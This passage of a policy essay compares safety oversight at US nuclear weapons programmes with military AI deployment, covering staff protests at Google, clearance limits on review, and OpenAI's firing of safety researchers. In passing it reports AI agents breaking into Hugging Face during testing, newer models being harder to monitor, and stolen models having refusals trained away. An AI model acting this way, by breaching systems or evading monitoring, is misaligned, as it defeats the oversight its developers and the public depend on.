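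In 1965 the commission also decided not to publish an updated study of the worst possible reactor accident, which had produced estimates as high as 45,000 deaths. It released the papers in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit.

The AEC was less wrong about the engineering than this suggests. The hearings led to small but important changes in the cooling rules, and the regulatory staff had never ignored the failed experiments. Something similar happened in 1969, when John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin of the Livermore weapons laboratory announced that permitted radiation levels could cause 17,000 extra cancers a year. Most specialists thought they were badly overestimating the risk, but the AEC still proposed cutting permissible releases from power plants by a factor of about 100, partly to reassure the public. By then, few critics trusted the AEC to enforce the new limits.

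On October 11, 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission into two agencies, which opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). One regulated civilian reactors, while the other promoted nuclear energy and took over the weapons plants. The second agency later became part of the Energy Department.

The AEC's conflict of interest came from protecting a commercial industry, not from its military work. But breaking up the agency ended the conflict only on the civilian side. In 1986 the new regulator still had no role in monitoring the Energy Department's nuclear operations, as the Los Angeles Times' *Documents Show Boundaries at Nuclear Waste Dump Are Foggy* reported. The weapons plants went on overseeing their own safety for about 14 years after Congress had decided that this was unsafe for power stations.

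### Rocky Flats and Los Alamos

Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, made the plutonium cores of American bombs. After a large fire in 1969, independent scientists found plutonium in the soil outside its fence, and the Atomic Energy Commission then disclosed that most of it had come from leaking drums of waste. By the 1980s the contractor, Rockwell, was breaking federal laws on hazardous waste and water pollution. A jury later found that Rockwell had also claimed bonuses from its customer, the Energy Department, while hiding from the department that blocks of toxic sludge and cement were failing to harden.

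James Stone, an engineer whom Rockwell had laid off, took his concerns to the FBI in 1987. On June 6, 1989, dozens of agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the Rocky Flats plant. It was very unusual for one part of the government to search another's weapons factory. Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. The raid did not confirm everything the agents had suspected, and the plea did not cover their most dramatic suspicion, that the plant was secretly burning waste at night. Rocky Flats stopped making plutonium cores in 1989 and never resumed.

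At Los Alamos in New Mexico, the laboratory's own management stopped the work. In 2011 technicians placed eight plutonium rods side by side to photograph them. Too much plutonium in one place can start a chain reaction, called a criticality accident, and the burst of radiation can kill anyone nearby. Several of the laboratory's specialists in preventing such accidents left in the following months. In June 2013 the director, Charles McMillan, paused most work in the plutonium building because he wasn't satisfied with its criticality safety, and some operations stayed shut for more than three years.

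The laboratory did not hide the pause, and federal inspectors mentioned its criticality problems in public reports. But most people learned about the photograph only in 2017, from an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organisation. It is hard to imagine a director at Rocky Flats in the 1980s halting weapons work for years on safety grounds. The underlying culture may have changed less. In June 2026 the same building had its fourth preventable glove box fire since 2023, according to *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026). Glove boxes are sealed cabinets for handling plutonium, and most of those in the building lack the automatic fire suppression that the rules require.

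### The Safety Board's access

Those inspectors work for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 because of growing concern about safety at the weapons plants. The energy secretary was and still is both "operator and regulator" of these sites (Sosson 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*). The Board inspects, publishes its findings and makes recommendations that the secretary must answer, but it can't close a building or fine anyone.

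That makes access its main power, and the law requires the secretary to give the Board prompt and "unfettered" access. For most of three decades the department cooperated. In 2018 it tried to restrict the Board through an internal order, and Congress responded by narrowing the secretary's power to refuse access, according to the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the laboratory's weapons work.

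The current dispute is worse. In a July report to Congress, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) called its access problems "the most significant in its history" and listed eight explicit refusals in six months. Officials had shut its staff out of a regular call on safety and operations and withheld schedules of experiments in Nevada. The Board also had to abandon a review of the electrical testers at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. A faulty tester could send stray current into a nuclear explosive.

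In a March 10 memorandum, the department told field staff that the secretary may refuse requests that fall outside the Board's jurisdiction, and officials have described some of the documents as internal or unfinished. The Board replies that the law lets the secretary turn away only people who lack a clearance or don't need the access for their duties. The Board seems to have the better case, given the wording Congress chose ("as the Board considers necessary"). But it is poorly placed to press that case because only one of its five seats is filled. It needs three members for a quorum, and The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum, the Board would lose the ability to issue formal recommendations.

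In August 2026 the department also revised 46 of its operating directives and cancelled four. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) defends the changes as a response to more than thirty years of complaints, including from Congress's own auditors, that the rules were needlessly complex. Those complaints were real, but in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats say the changes end standardised reporting of accidents and injuries. If so, the department is loosening its rules and losing its means of noticing whether that was a mistake, just as it increases weapons production. In late November the Board was still trying to get full access in Nevada, according to Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026).

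### Sandia's engineers and the one-in-a-million limit

Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, had a good safety culture and very little power. In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, set numerical limits on accidental nuclear detonation:

- In normal storage and handling, the chance had to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
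- In an accident such as a fire or a plane crash, it had to be below one in a million.
- If the conventional explosive inside went off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT also had to be below one in a million.

No test program could confirm such numbers, because nobody can stage millions of accidents. So Sandia's engineers looked for ways a weapon might fail, and found some by burning and crushing components. Insulation on a circuit board began to conduct electricity once it charred, and melting solder could make new connections. In a fire, current might therefore bypass a safety switch.

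In 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. His memo became public in 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it for his history *Command and Control*.

The engineers solved this by no longer relying on the complicated parts. They enclosed the components that fire the weapon in a barrier that blocks electricity. A switch in the barrier, the "strong link", lets current through only after receiving a particular pattern of signals that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A "weak link" inside the barrier is essential to detonation but fails early in a fire, so the heat should disable the weapon before it can defeat the strong link.

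Getting the armed forces to adopt this took much longer than inventing it. In November 1974 a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, warned the AEC in writing that many older bombs and missiles might not be safe in an accident, and urged it to refit or retire them. The first bomb with the complete new system entered service in 1977, but older weapons stayed on bombers that stood fueled and ready for takeoff. In June 1990, more than 15 years after Fowler's letter, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took one of the most worrying, a short-range attack missile, off those bombers. He did so after the heads of the weapons laboratories had raised the problem with Congress and newspapers had reported it.

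The Air Force delayed because refitting old weapons took money from new ones, and every added safety device might stop a bomb from working when the president ordered its use. The danger also looked theoretical, since no American weapon had ever detonated by accident. Many of these reasons would apply to any expensive safety fix for a military AI system, including one that makes the system refuse more often. Sandia had no right to insist on the refits. Its customer decided how much risk to accept, and the people near the airfields did not know that decision was being made.

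### SUBSAFE after the loss of the Thresher

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard, including 17 civilians. Navy investigators thought the most likely cause was a burst pipe joint. Before the Thresher sailed, its shipyard had tested 145 of roughly 3,000 joints of that kind with ultrasound and found that about 14 percent of those tested were substandard. The yard did not test the rest because that would have delayed the submarine's return to sea.

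Within months the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a program deliberately limited to keeping water out of a submarine and making sure it can surface if water gets in. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003, in testimony reproduced by SpaceRef, that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Three certified submarines have returned to port after serious collisions, according to *Lessons from the Loss of the USS Thresher* (2022), published in the shipbuilder's newsletter EB Landing.

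The comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect a little, because many of the 16 submarines lost were primitive. Only three of them were lost after the Second World War, or about one every six years. At that rate the Navy would have lost around ten more by now, so the improvement is still very large. Better technology can't explain all of it, because the Soviet and Russian navies also had nuclear submarines, and accidents sank at least four of them at sea between 1970 and 2000.

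Three separate authorities have to agree before a submarine goes to sea. The program manager is responsible for cost and schedule, but may choose only among options that an independent technical authority has approved. A safety and quality office then checks that the yard met the requirements. The manager can't overrule either of the other two to meet a deadline. The engineer Nancy Leveson, who describes this arrangement in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), considers it central to the program's success.

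Two kinds of audit support SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. Each submarine needs a certification audit before sea trials and unrestricted operations, according to Duryea's *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*. A functional audit examines the policies and everyday practices of a shipyard or other facility. Most of the auditors come from other SUBSAFE facilities, so they know the work and can expect their own facilities to be audited too. They accept only what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning records of measurements, tests or observations that someone else can verify, so an experienced welder's assurance that a joint is fine isn't enough.

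Even this system missed a fraud that lasted from 1985 to 2017. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. The colleague training to replace her noticed the fraud, which auditors had missed. Verifiable test records are of limited use unless someone repeats the tests.

### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, the organisation that builds and oversees the US Navy's nuclear reactors, has an even better record. The Navy has never had a reactor accident that released significant radiation. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran Naval Reactors for more than thirty years, placed his own representatives in shipyards, and they reported to him instead of to the yard. He also went on the first sea trials of most of the nuclear submarines built in his time, so his own safety depended on how well they were built.

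The rules since Rickover preserve much of the independence he had. The director serves for eight years, far longer than most senior officers stay in a post, and answers to both the Navy and the Energy Department. This shields the director from short-term pressure to deliver ships. The organisation both designs the reactors and judges their safety, so it combines duties much as the AEC did, and the Safety Board has no authority over it. Its success is evidence against the view that self-regulation always fails. It has still had ordinary failings. In 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors over a cheating ring at a nuclear training site that had gone unnoticed for about seven years.

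### High reliability or luck?

Scholars have argued since the 1980s about whether good organisation can make dangerous technology safe. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to manage it: air traffic control, an electricity company with a nuclear plant, and Navy aircraft carriers. They watched carrier crews land jets on a short, crowded deck, often at night. The crews were mostly very young and their members changed constantly, yet accidents were much rarer than those conditions would suggest.

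The Berkeley group attributed this to habits that other organisations could in principle copy. Crews trained constantly, and several people watched every critical step. When things got busy, authority passed from the highest-ranking person to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. People who reported their own mistakes could expect thanks more often than punishment.

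Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested these ideas against the military's handling of nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He started from Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that failures are bound to happen in systems that have parts interacting in unexpected ways and leave little time to intervene. Sagan found a great many near misses in declassified files, although nuclear command had seemed a hard case for Perrow's theory because it had never produced an accidental war.

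One close call happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to trigger the signal to launch interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. The pilots were already moving when an officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights to stop them. Sagan also found that some safety measures had created new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near the warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that its crew could report whether a loss of contact meant an attack. In 1968 the bomber crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar, the crash might have been mistaken for an attack.

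Sagan's most damaging evidence concerned obstacles to learning from mistakes. Units had reason to hide embarrassing incidents, commanders tended to blame individuals, and secrecy kept each organisation from studying the others' mistakes. In his 1994 essay *A Strawman Speaks Up*, La Porte replied that his group had described how a few organisations performed well and had never promised that anyone could prevent every accident.

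Both sides chose evidence that suited them. The Berkeley group picked organisations for their success and studied them with their permission. Sagan picked alarming incidents from a system that never had an accidental detonation, and it's hard to say how many near misses a safe system ought to have. But the Berkeley group thought honest reporting was essential, and on that question Sagan's archives are better evidence than the group's visits, because crews may behave differently when professors are watching. The record of the weapons plants also supports Sagan. SUBSAFE is the best evidence against his view, since it has kept up its results for six decades, through many changes of leadership.

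### What separates the outcomes

| Organisation | Who could stop unsafe work | Outside inspectors | Who faced the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, 1949 | The people running the release | None | Neighbors and workers |
| Rocky Flats, 1980s | In practice, nobody before the FBI | Little effective access | Workers and neighbors |
| Los Alamos, 2013 | The laboratory's director | Safety Board, with access | Mainly workers |
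| Sandia, 1974–1990 | The military customer | None with authority | Air crews and the public |
| SUBSAFE | Technical and safety authorities | None outside the Navy | Crews and shipyard staff |
| Naval Reactors | Its own director | Advisory reviews only | Crews and shipyard staff |

Independent authority to stop work is the factor that best matches the differences in safety results. Outside inspectors seem to matter most where that authority is missing, since the submarine programs did well with almost no outside inspectors. Danger to an organisation's own people helps only if those people have influence. An admiral on a test dive could change how the submarine program ran, but Rocky Flats workers had no such influence over the plant, even though they breathed its air every day.

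Six cases, all famous, can't establish a rule. How visible the harm is may matter as much as any factor in the table. Nobody could hide the loss of a submarine from 129 families, but thyroid disease is easy to deny when it appears decades later and has several possible causes. Military work by itself predicts very little about safety culture, because the safest organisations here are also the most military. But defense ties did make the failures easier to hide, which let them last longer.

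### How far the conditions hold for AI developers

A developer that runs its own model, as OpenAI does for the Pentagon, has the technical ability to stop it in seconds. But for mission-critical systems, NSPM-11, the president's memorandum on military AI, leaves that decision to the customer, who also held it while Sandia waited. SUBSAFE avoids conflict with operations by putting its strongest checks before a submarine sails, when a delay costs money but no one is under fire. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an office inside the Pentagon, separate from the program's managers, that could keep a model off a classified network. The Pentagon's operational testing office could grow into this role, but the 2025 staff cuts make that less likely.

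No outside inspector has a legal right of access to AI developers like the Safety Board's, and pre-release testing still depends mostly on developers' consent. A law would help, but the Safety Board had a strong one, and the department it oversees still shut it out of meetings while board seats were empty. A similar body for AI would need seats that the president can't leave empty, and perhaps a rule halting any work it is refused access to.

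The danger from military AI falls mostly on people outside the company that developed it, often in another country, and the developer may never hear about a mistake. Developers run their newest models on their own networks, which gives them a reason to care about models that sabotage code or leak secrets, but that incentive doesn't extend to errors that appear only in military work. Soldiers also face danger from a faulty system, and they may be its most effective critics if their complaints reach the engineers.

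SUBSAFE also had advantages that AI developers can't copy by reorganising. Its engineers understood the failure they were trying to prevent. A pipe joint that passes inspection today will be nearly the same next month, and if it leaks, the Navy can trace the part to the foundry that cast it. The program changed its safety criteria 37 times in its first 11 years, about once every three and a half months, so frequent revision is not an obstacle in itself. But those criteria applied to submarines that took years to build, while AI developers replace their models every few months and often can't explain why the old ones failed. According to Perrow's theory, accidents keep happening under these conditions, however good the organisation is.

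Sandia's work is probably more useful here, because its engineers also faced a system too complicated to test to the required standard. They made safety depend on a few simple parts that they understood. The equivalent for AI is to limit what a model can reach, either by putting a physical switch between the model and a weapon or by using a separate program that lets through only a short list of commands. The developer doesn't have to retest such barriers from scratch every time it retrains the model. They work best when the permitted actions are few and easy to specify, as they are for arming a bomb. An AI agent that reads intelligence, writes code and sends messages has no single correct signal for a strong link to recognise, and each task that a military command adds to the agent's permissions makes the barrier harder to design.

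## What happens to staff dissent and outside scrutiny inside AI developers?

Google's employees once swayed a decision about a military contract within a few months, while Sandia's engineers waited more than 15 years for the Air Force to act on their warnings. In the spring of 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract.

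In April 2026 more than 600 employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, urging him to refuse all classified work. Google signed its classified deal with the Pentagon anyway, and news of the deal broke within about a day of the letter.

The 2018 petitioners argued that Google should not be in the business of war. The 2026 signatories also worried that harmful uses on classified networks might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). At least 20 directors and vice presidents signed the 2026 petition openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. But it had the support of about one in 300 employees at Google's parent company, compared with roughly one in twenty for the 2018 petition. The company had grown from about 85,000 employees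 to about 190,000 between the two petitions.

### Why the second protest failed

*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) collects explanations from current and former staff. Laura Nolan, a former Google engineer (not the reporter) who resigned over Maven, says that layoffs have weakened tech workers and that companies now hope AI will replace some of them. This probably explains why fewer ordinary engineers signed. It is less convincing for the people who build Google's best models, because rival companies compete to hire them.

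Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, reasoned that Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit but would care a great deal about losing ten stars, or even one (Turner, 2026, *Why I left Google DeepMind*). He therefore appealed to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean and had lunch with him in March. Dean publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, but he stayed at Google when it signed its own deal. Turner infers from the deal's weak terms that Dean never threatened to leave, though Turner can't know what Dean said in private.

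Google had also made organising harder. Laura Nolan says it closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. In 2024 it fired dozens of people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. Google never announced the 2026 deal to staff, and Turner learned of it at 11:45 p.m. from a group on the messaging app Signal. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that some colleagues had not heard of the letter. Some open argument continued. Turner posted his objections in a large DeepMind channel, and more than 125 people marked their approval.

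Competitors' deals made it harder for Google's management to refuse the Pentagon than in 2018, when a company could expect to lose only the work. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted "all lawful" uses, and the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing. Google was also defending itself against the government in antitrust cases, which Turner listed among the pressures likely to make it give in. Maven was worth only about $9 million at first, by Google's own account to staff, though Google also withdrew in 2018 from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because of its new AI principles.

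It is harder to show that support for defense work has grown among AI professionals. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Most opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to other military uses, especially logistics. In a survey published in 2020 by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, most American AI professionals were positive or neutral about Pentagon-funded projects. Bowne found in 2023 that decision-makers at AI companies saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its procurement rules. The surveys covered different groups and used different questions, and all predate the current contracts. They do suggest that the Maven petitioners' views were never universal among AI professionals.

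The consequences of refusing probably best explain Google's decision, while employees' fear for their jobs and tighter control of internal discussion better explain why the protest was smaller. Those consequences came from how the government behaved as a customer. The job fears and tighter control came from ordinary management decisions that Google would have had reasons to make even without defense work.

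The protests still had some effect. Pentagon officials hesitated over Google because they remembered Maven and had seen Google researchers sign the brief for Anthropic, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. Turner also credits Google's ethics review with ending its bid for a drone contract.

Dissent achieved more at OpenAI, where staff objected to the February deal and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman apologised for how "sloppy" the deal had looked, and within three days the company had firmer terms on surveillance. The customers may have had more influence than the employees. Google's deal attracted less attention two months later, and the DeepMind researcher thought the company was counting on people having lost interest.

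### Those who left

At least one senior employee left OpenAI over its Pentagon deal. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, said in March 2026 that domestic surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation than they got. In June a Google director resigned over the company's military contracts, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026). Turner, who left Google DeepMind on June 9, concludes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that society can't rely on principled individuals and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

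Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London who worked on making electricity grids more efficient, stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public. She took sick leave and holiday until she formally resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with the researchers who have quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity. Her objections had begun with Project Nimbus, so the Pentagon deal was the last of several causes.

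Some of her colleagues organised instead. On May 5, DeepMind's UK staff asked management to recognise two unions, and the organisers wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026).

Dean's departure from Google in August does not belong on this list. Turner praised him for leaving but acknowledges that no public information connects the decision with the Pentagon. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, gives more ordinary reasons for DeepMind's troubles that summer.

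Liguori also spoke out at some legal risk. Google employees had signed agreements never to disparage the company, even after leaving. DeepMind staff challenged the clause because it could silence warnings about AI risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce it against people who criticise Google after they leave, according to Breese's *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (2026). The clause was a commercial restriction that also covered people with no defense work, and Google could drop it at any time, whereas no company can waive the government's secrecy rules.

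### What a clearance does to internal review

Suppose an intelligence unit uses a developer's model to summarise intercepted calls, and the summaries sometimes leave out a speaker's denial. On an ordinary commercial product, an engineer who noticed this could post examples in an internal channel, and anyone on the safety team could investigate. On a classified network, the same fault would take a different route:

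1. **Someone has to see it.** The calls and summaries stay on the classified network. At the developer, only a person with the right clearance and a need to know about that program may look at them, usually in an approved room without a phone. If the contract gives the company no view of the network, as Anthropic's did not, it depends on the customer to notice.
2. **The cleared employee needs help.** Most of the safety team can't see the summaries. The employee can suggest testing the model on public transcripts, but may need the agency's approval first if the request would reveal what the unit is doing.
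3. **Uncleared colleagues run the test.** They may find that the model drops denials. They can't learn how often this happens in real use, whether anyone acted on a bad summary, or whether their transcripts resemble the real ones.
4. **Someone decides whether to pause.** The uncleared majority can argue that the model is unreliable, but an official can reply that they don't know the circumstances. They have no way to check whether that is true.

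This can work well if an agency is willing to help. The nuclear specialists who tested Claude turned secret knowledge into a list of warning signs that uncleared engineers could use. But they were helping a company block misuse by the public, and an agency has less reason to help outsiders examine its own mistakes.

Foreign staff face the tightest limits. A non-citizen can get limited access to a particular secret program, but this is rare and doesn't extend to top secret material. Export rules can also keep unclassified technical data about weapons from foreign colleagues. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Some of them have since become citizens, so a clearance rule would exclude fewer than the figure suggests. An American classified program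 probably couldn't use much of the safety expertise at Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

Google's contract can weaken internal review further. It requires the company to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to Turner and to Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who spoke to Fortune. A safety team might therefore have to loosen a filter without learning what the government wants to do. Bullock found no such duty in the passages OpenAI has published, but OpenAI has published less of its contract.

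A company's board may know little more about classified work than the safety team does. To hold classified contracts, a company needs a cleared top executive and a cleared security officer, but it can often formally exclude other directors from classified information. Those directors would vote on the company's strategy without knowing how part of its business is doing. OpenAI may be better placed than most because its board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the NSA. He would understand a classified warning, though he might also be more comfortable with military work than a director from another background.

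Turner had proposed a partial remedy for Google in a 25-page framework. A seven-member review body, chosen by the chief scientist, would have advised on contracts and checked whether customers kept to them, without exposing secrets. Google Cloud, which sells to the Pentagon, would have had two of the seats. The body could have delayed a deal by at most ten days, and a yearly report to all AI staff would have disclosed any case in which management overruled it. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, referred the proposal to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment. The plan was modest enough for a company to accept, but it relied on the chief scientist, Dean, to appoint independent people, and he left within five months.

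Google has since moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department. Critics fear the team will lose access and independence, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. No public information connects the move with defense work. The move still matters for classified deployments because a team further from the engineers has fewer informal ways to hear about a fault.

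### Where a cleared employee can take a concern

An employee who gets no answer inside the company still has lawful options, although the obvious ones for an AI researcher are mostly closed.

| Who might be told | May they hear classified details? |
|---|---|
| Colleagues and company lawyers | Only with a clearance and a need to know |
| Company directors | Only those cleared for the program |
| The Pentagon's inspector general | Yes, through secure channels |
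| Congress | Yes, by secure procedures, usually through the relevant committees |
| CAISI | Only if the agency that controls the information agrees |
| A state or foreign regulator | In practice, no |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | Not unless the government clears its staff and brings them in |
| The press | No, and telling them can be a crime |

Section 4701 of Title 10 of the US Code, the main law protecting whistleblowers at defense contractors, forbids a contractor to punish an employee for reporting a violation of law related to a defense contract, gross mismanagement, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The employee can report to an inspector general, a member of Congress, the Pentagon official overseeing the contract, or a company manager whose job is to investigate misconduct. Staff gain from a defense tie in this respect, because people who work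 only on commercial products have no inspector general to report to.

However, the protection fits AI safety concerns poorly. An engineer may believe that a model is unreliable at a lawful task but be unable to identify a specific danger. Staff can disclose classified details only to people entitled to receive them. The law also refers to contracts, so a company might argue that it doesn't cover staff working under a prototype agreement.

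Separate rules apply to work for intelligence agencies such as the NSA. Contractors' employees can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Congress did not clearly extend the main ban on retaliation to contractors' employees until 2018, five years after one of them, Edward Snowden, leaked NSA documents. Complaints do not always reach Congress on time. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, although the inspector general had found it urgent and credible. The committees received it about a month later, after the dispute had become public.

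A government can also end a cleared employee's career by withdrawing the clearance. The law forbids doing this in reprisal, but since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, courts have been very reluctant to question the merits of clearance decisions. An employee who can work only on classified projects therefore risks more by complaining than Turner did by resigning.

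California's SB 53 gives limited protection to employees who assess catastrophic risks and report them to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. The law's exception for lawful federal activity also applies to this protection, and a state can't authorise anyone to reveal federal secrets.

None of this stops employees from discussing unclassified matters, such as a contract's published terms or their own reasons for leaving. Turner and Liguori could speak as freely as they did because they objected to a deal, not to anything they had seen on a classified network. The restrictions fall most heavily on the people who best know how the military uses these models.

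### The case for locking up the weights

AI developers have a strong safety reason to make their security much tighter. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or usage policy. The thief can also train away its refusals, and the developer can't recall the stolen copy. Even a developer that tests its models very well could, through poor security, supply a dangerous model to the people those tests were meant to protect against.

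In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute with close ties to the Pentagon, describe 38 ways an attacker might get a model's weights. They define five levels of security, the highest of which should stop most attacks by the most capable states, and conclude that companies would probably need government help to reach it. Their recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and watching for insider threats. US prosecutors alleged insider theft at Google in 2024, when they charged an engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with Chinese companies.

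A closer tie to the NSA can improve a developer's security. Horizon says cooperation under NSPM-11 could include joint exercises in which government and company teams attack the developer's systems, shared security research, hardening of data centers, and defenses against distillation. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers. The NSA knows how states steal data because it does this abroad, and few private security firms could match that knowledge.

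The usual reply is that giving fewer people access also leaves fewer people able to criticize the work. If only 50 people can work with a model, it is less likely that one of them will notice a strange result and persist in investigating it. Vetting may also select for people who are comfortable with military work and unlikely to raise objections. The Manhattan Project's compartmentalization caused a similar problem, which the Los Alamos colloquium helped to reduce.

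A developer can protect a model's weights without hiding how the model behaves. It can keep the files on a few isolated machines and still let its whole safety team query the model through a controlled connection that makes copying the weights very hard. It can also share test results with hundreds of people who can't download the model. Some results, such as a working attack on encryption, are dangerous in themselves and need a small audience, as do training methods that a competitor could copy.

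Clearances are a less precise tool because they exclude people by citizenship and by program as well as by what they could steal. The NSA's proposed clearance rule for cryptography might stop some spies, but it would also exclude foreign experts who are among the people most likely to find an error. If a developer needs cleared reviewers, it could reduce the damage by clearing many of its sceptics and letting them report to someone who doesn't sell to the Pentagon.

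### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, after investigating how they had handled sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1. By then the company had a classified deal with the Pentagon, staff with security clearances, and engineers working with military commands. If defense ties make a developer less tolerant of people who talk to outsiders, the effect might be expected to appear in a case like this.

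OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had committed a "breach of trust" and violated clear policies. A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' work and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company has not said publicly which policies it says they violated or what information was involved.

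The three researchers give different accounts of their firings. Korbak said OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, the evaluation group the company had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni was working with other companies on keeping advanced models possible to monitor. According to the researchers' open letter, he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang said OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the email for recruiting, that she had asked to have that access removed, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

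All three denied leaking to The Information, which had reported that OpenAI's newest models were harder to monitor. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Each of the three had either called in September for AI developers to control the pace of progress or publicly raised safety concerns. That timing is suggestive but fits either account, because people who worry about safety are also the most likely to share information with outside evaluators.

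No public evidence links the dismissals to defense work. Neither side has mentioned classified information, a clearance or a Pentagon contract. The researchers had reason to name such a cause if they knew of one, but they blamed corporate interests. The disputed contacts concerned a break-in during OpenAI's own testing and the design of its models, and OpenAI had commercial and legal reasons to control information about both.

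In April 2024, more than a year before its first large Pentagon contract, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a harmless planning document with three outside researchers for comment. He also said the company had been unhappy that he sent the board a memo warning that its defenses against foreign spies were inadequate. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. The case is similar enough to what happened in 2026 to suggest that OpenAI didn't need a defense tie to act this way.

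An indirect link is still possible, since OpenAI might have tightened its rules on outside contact to meet the "insider-risk" requirements in the June 2026 executive order. The dates of its policy changes would help settle this. If the rules the researchers allegedly broke existed before June, the order can't have produced them. If OpenAI wrote them that summer, its agreement with the government would be worth reading. The researchers' letter says that policies on the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time".

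## How does China's military-civil fusion affect its AI developers?

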